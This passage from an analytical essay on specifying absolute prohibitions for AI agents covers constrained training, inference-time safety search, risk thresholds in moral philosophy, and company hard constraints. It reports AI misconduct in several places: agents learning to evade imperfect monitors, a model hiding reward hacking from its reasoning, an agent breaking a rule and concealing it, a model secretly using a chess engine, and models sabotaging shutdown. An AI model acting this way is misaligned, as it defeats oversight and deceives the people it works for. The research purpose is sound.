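| | SACPO | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
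| | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

The Safe RLHF rows show safety compensation. On Alpaca-7B, the average cost is far below zero, yet about one answer in 11 is unsafe. With RePO, about one in 25 is unsafe, and the helpfulness score is also higher. Since the two methods differ mainly in how they treat negative costs, this is good evidence that limiting the cost of every answer works better than limiting the average.

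RePO is still a long way from zero violations. Its best safety rate was measured with the same cost model that guided its training, so that rate is probably too high. GPT-4 rated 28% of its answers as unsafe. The strict rule also covers only the prompts in the training data, and users will write others.

### Why forbidden answers remain possible

Even perfect training of this kind would leave forbidden answers with some probability, because the model chooses each token from a softmax distribution. SACPO's formula for the best policy makes this explicit:

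new probability = old probability × e^(λg/β) / Y

Here g is the answer's safety score, λ is the multiplier, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. Y is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose λ/β is 10, a harmful answer has a safety score of −0.5, and a refusal has a score of 0.5. A model that gave each answer half the time before training will then give the harmful one about once in 22,000 times. Doubling λ/β lowers this to about once in 485 million, but no finite value lowers it to zero.

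Many systems truncate the next-token distribution before sampling. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest. Suppose p is 0.95 and, at the start of its reply to a harmful request, a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 97% and "Sure" 2%. Truncation removes "Sure", so the model never starts with it. But truncation removes only unlikely tokens, even if a likely one is forbidden. If a user rewords the request and the probabilities become 90% and 8%, both words remain and the model starts with "Sure" about 8% of the time. Always choosing the most likely token removes the randomness, but then a prompt that makes "Sure" the most likely word produces it every time.

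Developers can mask an exact string, such as the name of a payment tool, or not give the agent that tool. Either measure works if the agent has no other way to cause the violation. An agent that can write and run its own code may be able to make the same payment with a command that the mask doesn't cover.

Refusing is the language model's equivalent of staying at the depot. It is a safe response to almost any prompt, so the model can usually follow the rule, though an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may still do damage. Training makes refusals more likely where they are needed, but it can also make them too common. Wachi and colleagues write that Safe RLHF often produces models that give harmless but unhelpful answers.

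Trained refusals can also be fragile. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) found that small random changes to a model's weights or internal signals can substantially weaken its safety training. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, can have a similar effect. A developer who tests the full model and then releases a quantized version therefore has to test that version too.

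### Searching for a safe answer

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces InferenceGuard, which searches for a safe answer while the model writes, without changing the model's weights. It applies the idea behind Sauté RL to text. Each token's cost reduces the remaining safety budget z, and once z falls to zero or below, the answer counts as infinitely bad.

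By the central theorem, if the best policy under this scoring has a finite expected loss, it keeps the total cost within the budget almost surely, as in the earlier result on infinite penalties. Ji and colleagues explain "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", but the term usually means a probability of exactly one, which is what the theorem gives for the exact optimum.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

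- No token has a negative cost, so later tokens can't make up for earlier ones.
- The internal signals that the method reads from the language model contain everything that affects future text and costs.
- The policy is exactly optimal.

"Safe" means only that the cost function's total stays within the budget. As written, the formula can't express a budget of zero, because z would start at zero and every answer would count as infinitely bad before the first token. Treating only negative values of z as violations would fix this.

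The practical algorithm approximates the optimal policy by searching:

1. The language model writes several possible continuations, each a fixed number of tokens long.
2. A small network called a critic estimates whether the finished answer will stay within the budget and how useful it will be.
3. A continuation gets a large penalty unless the critic considers it more likely than not to stay within the budget.
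4. The algorithm keeps the continuations with the best scores and repeats the process until the answers are complete.
5. The cost model checks the complete answers, and any answer over the budget gets the large penalty.

If a round finds no safe continuation, the algorithm bars the tokens it has already tried at the same positions, so the next attempt differs. A second version skips the critic when the cost model can score unfinished answers.

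Requiring only better than even odds is a weak test for a method that aims at certainty. The last step rejects answers that exceed the budget, but it can choose only from those the search found.

InferenceGuard worked well, especially when added to safety training. It kept 91.04% of answers within the budget with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training. With Beaver-7B-v3, which was trained with Safe RLHF, it kept 100% within the budget and earned the highest reward of the methods compared. The failures with Alpaca-7B don't contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about an optimal policy and InferenceGuard uses a limited search.

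The 100% result only means that every answer stayed within a cost budget of 10, so an answer could contain text that the cost model scored as somewhat harmful and still count as safe. The highest total cost was just under the budget, as one would expect when the optimizer is allowed any cost up to that limit. The dataset has 3,400 test prompts, so by the rule of three, even a perfect record on all of them would only show that the rate of unsafe answers is below about 0.09% for similar prompts. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to future work.

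InferenceGuard used the same cost model to guide the search and to grade the results. The model came from Dai and colleagues, in whose tests such models agreed with human safety labels 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the training round. If a cost model is right 90% of the time about both harmful and harmless answers, and half of the candidate answers are harmful, then a tenth of the answers it accepts are harmful, even though it would score them as 100% safe. Choosing the most helpful of the accepted answers can raise that share, because a harmful answer often does more of what the user asked.

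### Violations that nobody detects

An agent can learn to exploit a monitor's errors during training. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) considers an agent that earns a reward for completing its task and receives a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If breaking a rule yields more reward on average, even after penalties, training favors treating the rule as an obstacle to get around.

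Suppose that the agent earns 8 points if it follows the rules and 10 if it breaks one. The monitor detects a fraction q of violations, and each detected violation costs M points. Breaking the rule then pays off whenever

M < 2/q

This is the courier's penalty threshold with the probability of detection, q, in place of the probability of an accident, but here the agent can influence q. With M = 100, an obvious violation that the monitor detects 90% of the time is worth −80 points, while a subtle one that it detects 1% of the time is worth 9. Raising M to 1,000 reduces the value of this subtle violation to 0, but one that the monitor detects only once in 1,000 times is still worth 9.

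If the monitor never detects some kind of violation, no penalty, even an infinite one, will deter it. Constrained methods have the same problem, since they can reduce detected violations to zero and satisfy their limit exactly while undetected violations continue.

Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor, and that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive to evade it. Separate safety training may not be enough either, because an agent that can tell it from ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during safety training. This argument is about incentives, so it shows what behavior training can favor but not how often that behavior occurs.

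An accident at Google provides some evidence. The company's developers wanted to discourage reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. As Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report, in one training run a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before answering. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

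| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had become rarer, when it had probably become more common. If the 26% increase refers to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46.

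In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model in the affected run to stop mentioning them. The affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

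### How often agents break explicit rules

An agent can understand a rule in its instructions and still break it. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official Google tutorial, that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its written reasoning, the agent identified the rule that applied and saw that it could comply by refusing. It then broke the rule and concealed this from the user. The case shows that such violations can happen without anyone trying to trick the agent, but it doesn't show how often they happen, and Google has since released newer models.

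Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, measured how often GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, used a chess engine when the prompt described a test of the model's own ability to beat a top chess program. The engine was available on the computer. GPT-6 Astra used it in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never disclosed using it in its final output. The true rate of engine use under these conditions is therefore very likely above 86%.

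Hoang doubted that this was a clear violation, since a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. In a second version, the prompt linked to a definition of "your own ability" that told the model to rely on its own knowledge and reasoning. GPT-6 Astra read the definition at the start of every attempt, didn't use the engine and lost all five games.

The difference between 20 out of 20 and 0 out of 5 is far too large to be due to chance, so the definition changed the model's behavior. The five clean attempts are much weaker evidence that the model will always obey the clearer rule. A model that used the engine 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of five clean attempts in a row, and showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean attempts.

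## How to specify an absolute prohibition for an AI agent

Hoang's chess experiment suggests that a more precise rule can change what a language model does. But a precise rule can still be impossible to follow, or can permit what the designer wanted to prevent.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent run its servers and email, and wants its customers' private records never to reach outsiders. It could write the rule in four ways:

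1. **Forbid an outcome.** No customer record may ever leak.
2. **Forbid an action of the agent's own.** The agent must never knowingly send a customer record to an outsider.
3. **Forbid risky actions.** The agent must never do anything that, as far as it knows, has more than a 0.5% chance of leaking a record.
4. **Put safety first.** The agent must choose the option with the lowest chance of a leak, and consider usefulness only to break ties.

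In the first test case, hackers are attacking the server that holds the records. If the agent does nothing, the chance of a leak is 1%. Moving the records to another server lowers it to 0.2%. Shutting down the company's whole network lowers it to 0.19% but stops all business for a day.

In the second case, a dishonest employee threatens to publish five records unless the agent sends one to a buyer. The agent is certain that the employee will do as promised, and it has no other way to prevent the publication.

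| Rule | Server under attack | Employee's threat |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid the outcome | No option complies | Neither option complies |
| Forbid the agent's own action | All three options comply | Refuse |
| Forbid risks above 0.5% | Move the records or shut down | Refuse if only leaks by the agent count, otherwise neither option complies |
| Safety first | Shut down | A tie, or send one record if the number of leaks matters |

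The first rule fails because leaks also depend on chance and on other people. The second always leaves the agent a permitted action, but it gives no guidance about the attack. The agent could comply by doing nothing, which is the most dangerous option. The company would therefore need to add a lower-ranked goal, such as keeping the risk of leaks low at a reasonable cost.

The second rule also protects the agent from blackmail, because threats can't get the agent to send a record. An agent that minimizes the expected number of leaks would send the record if it thought the threat had more than a 20% chance of being real, since a 20% chance of five leaks has the same expected number of leaks as one certain leak. Anyone who could make such a threat sound plausible could obtain records from that agent.

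Philosophers call rules of the second kind constraints. Tarsney explains in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that people must not break a constraint even to stop five others from breaking it, or to avoid breaking it five times themselves. For example, a constraint against lying forbids someone from telling one lie now even if that is the only way to avoid telling five equally bad lies later.

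Constrained training doesn't necessarily teach an agent to refuse a violation that would prevent several later ones. A constrained MDP adds up violations over a whole run, so an agent that minimizes the total commits one violation to avoid five. A limit of exactly zero prevents this as long as some policy avoids every violation. If none does, a method that settles for the lowest achievable total, such as SB-TRPO, will still train the agent to commit one violation to avoid five. An action mask that checks only the current action will block that violation regardless of how many later ones it would prevent.

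### Why small permitted risks add up

An agent often can't be sure whether an action is of the forbidden kind. For example, it may not know whether a file contains a customer record. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply an absolute prohibition in such cases. If the rule forbids every action that might be a violation, it forbids almost everything, because the probability of a violation is hardly ever exactly zero. If it forbids only actions that are certain to be violations, it almost never applies. The third way is to forbid actions whose probability of being a violation is above a threshold, as the company's third rule does.

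Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that thresholds give contradictory results when actions combine. In their example, two skiers are on separate paths down a mountain, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier. The moral rule allows killing a deliberate attacker, but absolutely forbids killing someone who is causing the danger innocently. Suppose that the threshold is 5%, and that each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent:

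1. Shooting the first skier carries a 4% risk of breaking the rule, so it is permissible.
2. The same is true of shooting the second skier.
3. Shooting both carries a risk of 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so it is not permissible.

Jackson and Smith challenge the possible reply that only the individual shots matter by imagining a marksman who can kill both skiers with one bullet. The rule forbids this shot because its risk is 7.84%, yet it permits two separate shots with exactly the same result.

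The courier has the same problem when its safest route has a 0.1% risk of an accident. A limit of 0.2% per trip permits any number of trips, even though 1,000 trips on that route have a 63% chance of causing at least one accident. A limit of 0.2% over the courier's lifetime permits two trips, after which it must stop permanently.

A lifetime limit also makes the permitted risk depend on the past. In Huemer's example, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next trial, where another jury would need only 95%. Thousands of copies of a language model can work at once, so its developer would have to decide whether they share one limit. A threshold therefore needs a stated unit, such as a single action, a conversation or a year of use by all copies.

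Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) propose limiting the risk to each person instead of the total risk. The risk to each skier is then below the limit, with either one bullet or two. Huemer objects with a wartime example in which the limit is 10%. A soldier can end the war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. Each inhabitant faces a 10% risk, which is within the limit, so the rule allows the soldier to destroy a city but forbids shooting the man.

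Tarsney defends thresholds by applying them to each choice separately. If the marksman could shoot the skiers one at a time, shooting both with a single bullet still counts as two choices, and both are permissible. But if the only possible shot kills both, there is one choice, with a risk of 7.84%, and the marksman must let twenty people die. Tarsney admits this is very counterintuitive but thinks every alternative open to an absolutist is worse.

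Tarsney illustrates the difficulty with a chain of cases. If it is right to run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, it seems right to do so 1,000 times, with different people each time. This saves 10,000 people, but the chance that at least one innocent person dies is 99.996%, and about ten die on average. It is hard to explain why this is permissible but killing exactly ten innocent people to save the same 10,000 is not.

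### A prohibition with a finite weight

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) and *Absolute Prohibitions Under Risk* (Black, 2020) reply to the critics using ordinary expected utility. Both papers put an upper bound on the total value of everything a violation could achieve, and make a violation bad enough to outweigh that bound.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example. Suppose that saving lives is worth at most 100 in total, and that killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. Then no number of lives saved can justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a risk of up to 10% can be acceptable, because 10% of 1,000 is 100.

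This is the same finite penalty with a limit on the reward. If the reward is at most G and the penalty is M, the prohibition is absolute for violations that the agent knows are certain, but it allows a probability of violation up to G/M.

Near the bound, the agent becomes extremely averse to risk. If it has achieved 90 of the 100 possible points, it can gain at most 10 more, so the highest risk it will accept falls from 10% to 1%. The prohibition therefore gets stricter as the agent does more good, which few designers would intend. A separate bound for each task would prevent this, but then the risks from many tasks could again add up.

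Huemer prefers to give up absolute prohibitions. If a violation that is sure to happen has weight W, a violation with probability p has weight pW, and a large enough benefit can outweigh either. Lazar, Lee-Stronach and Black treat risk in much the same way, but they bound the benefits, so no benefit can outweigh a violation that is sure to happen.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI forbid

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants them to behave. The document relies mostly on Claude's judgment, but it also lists hard constraints, things Claude should never do. One forbids attempts to "kill or disempower" humanity, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026).

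The January 2026 version closely follows the second form of rule. Its hard constraints restrict what Claude does but don't require it to stop others from doing what they forbid. Claude should keep to them even if someone will later retrain it to break one as a result. They apply in flagrant cases, where Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it would be doing something forbidden. Claude uses judgment in other cases. Refusing always satisfies every hard constraint at once, so the constraints can't conflict.

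This wording avoids infeasibility and removes the incentive to commit one violation to prevent others. But "quite likely" is still a threshold, even without a number. A person could split a forbidden project into many requests, each of which seems unlikely to be part of such a project. Claude would then have to rely on judgment to recognize the pattern.

In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic says it wants Claude's ethics to stay within these constraints mainly because its attempt to give Claude good values might fail. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution intends, and that some specialized models don't fully fit it.

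The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes among its "red-line principles" a commitment that the company's models "should never be used to facilitate critical and high severity harms". This is closer to forbidding an outcome than an action, because it covers what people do with a model's answers, whether or not the model knows about it. If someone hides the purpose of a question well enough, the model can help cause such a harm without making any recognizable mistake, so it could guarantee compliance only by refusing nearly everything.

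The other kind consists of instructions to the model itself. Neither users nor the companies that build on the model can override the highest-ranking ones, which are mostly prohibitions. If two of these conflict, the model should default to inaction. Like Anthropic's provision on refusal, this rule leaves the model a permitted option in every case.

The company's promise can reasonably be broader than the model's instructions, because the company can also close accounts or withdraw a product. Some red lines restrict only the company. For example, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits to never using hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

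It also matters whether the rule prohibits causing harm intentionally or knowingly. Huemer describes a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot knows that most of the victims will be innocent but doesn't care. The plan would work just as well if they were all soldiers, so harming innocent people isn't part of the pilot's aim. Similarly, an agent might email a whole database to finish a task sooner, knowing that it contains customer records but not aiming to leak them. A rule would cover this case if it prohibited knowing leaks, but not if it prohibited only intentional ones.

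A rule that depends on what the agent knows has its own loophole, because an agent that never opens the file doesn't know what is in it. If checking takes time and may block a rewarding action, training could favor agents that don't check. The company could also require the agent to inspect every file before sending it, which a program can enforce more easily than a rule about what the agent knows.

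### Ranking values inside the agent

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to build a safety ranking into the values an agent maximizes. An agent is corrigible if people can correct it or shut it down without resistance. Nayebi gives an AI assistant five scores, in order of importance:

1. U₁ rewards waiting for a human's approval before acting.
2. U₂ penalizes changes to the chance that the off switch will work.
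3. U₃ rewards making only true statements.
4. U₄ penalizes actions that reduce what can still be achieved later.
5. U₅ rewards doing the task well.

The assistant maximizes the weighted sum α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅. Each weight must be larger than the next, and the gaps must satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

Here B is the largest possible size of the task score, and c is the size of the impact penalty that must outweigh any gain on the task. For example, with B = 1 and c = 0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 are enough. A lie lowers U₃ from 1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 12 points, and gains on the two lower-ranked scores can add back at most 7.

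Nayebi proves that these weights make the assistant corrigible in a one-round game where it can act, wait for a human or switch itself off. Every optimal policy waits for the human, preserves the switch, tells the truth and minimizes its impact. The theorem depends on the bound on the task score. The assistant can always comply with the first and third priorities by waiting and saying nothing, since silence contains no false statement.

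This ranking combines safety and task value into a single weighted sum, so its safety terms work like finite penalties, although Nayebi calls it lexicographic. As in Lazar and Lee-Stronach's proposal, safety outweighs the task only if the task's value is bounded and violations are never very small. With the weights above, a 2-point gain on the task could outweigh an impact penalty of less than 0.4.

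The result for learned scores allows some failures. Suppose that the learned total score is wrong by at most e₁, and that the assistant's policy falls short of the best achievable score by at most e₂. The probability of a failure is then at most

C · (e₂ + 4e₁)

where C depends on the gaps between the weights and equals 3.2 in this example. If the sum in brackets is 0.01, the bound is 3.2%. Lowering it to one in a million requires a sum of about 0.0000003. Nayebi extends the result to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, where the probability of a violation is again bounded but not zero.

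Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether that agent will ever stop being corrigible. Such a check is possible over a fixed number of steps, so an auditor could certify, for example, that an agent will commit no violation in the next 1,000 steps.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that a weighted sum isn't enough for an agent that must obey a shutdown instruction. Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, meaning that enough small values add up to more than any large one. If obeying is worth 1,000 points and each completed task is worth 1, an agent would evade shutdown if doing so let it complete 1,001 more tasks. The paper instead gives the instruction strict priority over every task, which requires abandoning the continuity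 axiom. Nayebi can use finite weights by assuming that the task score is bounded, which Benavoli and colleagues don't assume.

They add that the agent's preference about shutting down has to depend on what the human wants. An agent that always preferred to keep running would try to block the shutdown button, and one that always preferred to shut down would try to get someone to press it. The agent should prefer to shut down only when the human asks it to. They acknowledge that agents can't easily learn this from ordinary data about human preferences.

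In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, several earlier language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though developers usually intend the system prompt to rank higher. Putting a rule in the system prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will give it the highest priority.

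Strict priority also makes the agent with the attacked server stop all business to reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points. H. Orri Stefánsson raises a similar objection to modeling the precautionary principle with strict priorities. Such a model either allows cyclic choices (A over B, B over C, and C over A), or leads to paralysis, or lets the smallest possible difference in value have extreme consequences.

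One remedy is to ignore very small risks. Barrington (2022) objects in *Deontological decision theory* that the way the possibilities are described then determines which risks the agent ignores. If the agent ignores risks below one in a million, it considers a leak with a probability of five in a million. But if it lists ten equally likely ways the leak could happen, each has a probability of one in two million, and the agent ignores them all.

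Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, suggests ignoring sufficiently abnormal outcomes, however probable they are. An engineer might find this natural, since a fault that requires several strange coincidences seems different from an ordinary but rare failure. But the designer would need a reliable account of what is normal, and an attacker could deliberately bring about an abnormal situation.

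*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) proposes that an agent work out which goals apply in each context before it chooses an action. The agent identifies a set of possible actions, estimates how each would affect goals such as helpfulness and privacy, and decides which goals are hard constraints. The possible actions include refusing, asking for clarification and passing the decision to a person, so the agent usually has a way to comply with the constraints.

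A constraint that applies only in some contexts suits privacy, because the same email can be harmless when sent to one person and a violation when sent to another. It is riskier for an absolute prohibition, because the agent has to recognize when the constraint applies. If the agent misses 1% of the relevant contexts, the rule goes unenforced there, even if the agent obeys it perfectly in the rest. For the few things an agent must never do, the designer could make the constraint apply in every context.

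### The case for stating a tolerance

Many engineers would object to calling any of these rules absolute. Even if a rule allows no violations, the system will fail at some rate, and stating a tolerance lets people discuss and test that rate. SATW, the Swiss academy of engineering sciences, notes that "residual risk" can mean either the risk that remains after all planned safety measures or the risk that people have judged acceptable. A rule of zero violations leaves the acceptable risk undefined, although the remaining risk is never zero in practice.

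A tolerance is also easier to verify than a requirement of zero violations, because enough clean trials can support the claim that a failure rate is low, but never that it is zero. Two companies might both promise zero violations even though one's system fails a thousand times as often as the other's. If both had to state a tolerance, customers and regulators could compare the two systems.

Public institutions already accept some risk of grave harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any large criminal justice system will almost certainly imprison some innocent people, and that governments allow technologies that are nearly certain to harm somebody. Refusing every such risk would rule out courts and most machines.

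Critics object that any particular threshold is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why 0.1% should be acceptable but 0.2% should not. This objection is weak against an engineering standard, which can be useful without being uniquely correct, but stronger if the threshold is supposed to separate right from wrong.

A more practical problem is that an agent whose objective includes a tolerance has a reason to use all of it, as the courier did. A per-attempt tolerance also offers little protection against determined attackers. If each attempt to extract a record has a one-in-a-million chance of success, an attacker who automates a million attempts will probably get at least one record.

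A developer can avoid the first problem by keeping the number out of the agent's instructions and rewards. The agent would follow a rule such as "never knowingly send a customer record to an outsider", and would always be able to refuse. The developer would separately publish the highest failure rate at which it will release the system, and stop using the system if tests or incidents show a higher rate. To address the second problem, the developer should publish this rate for a whole attack with a stated number of attempts.
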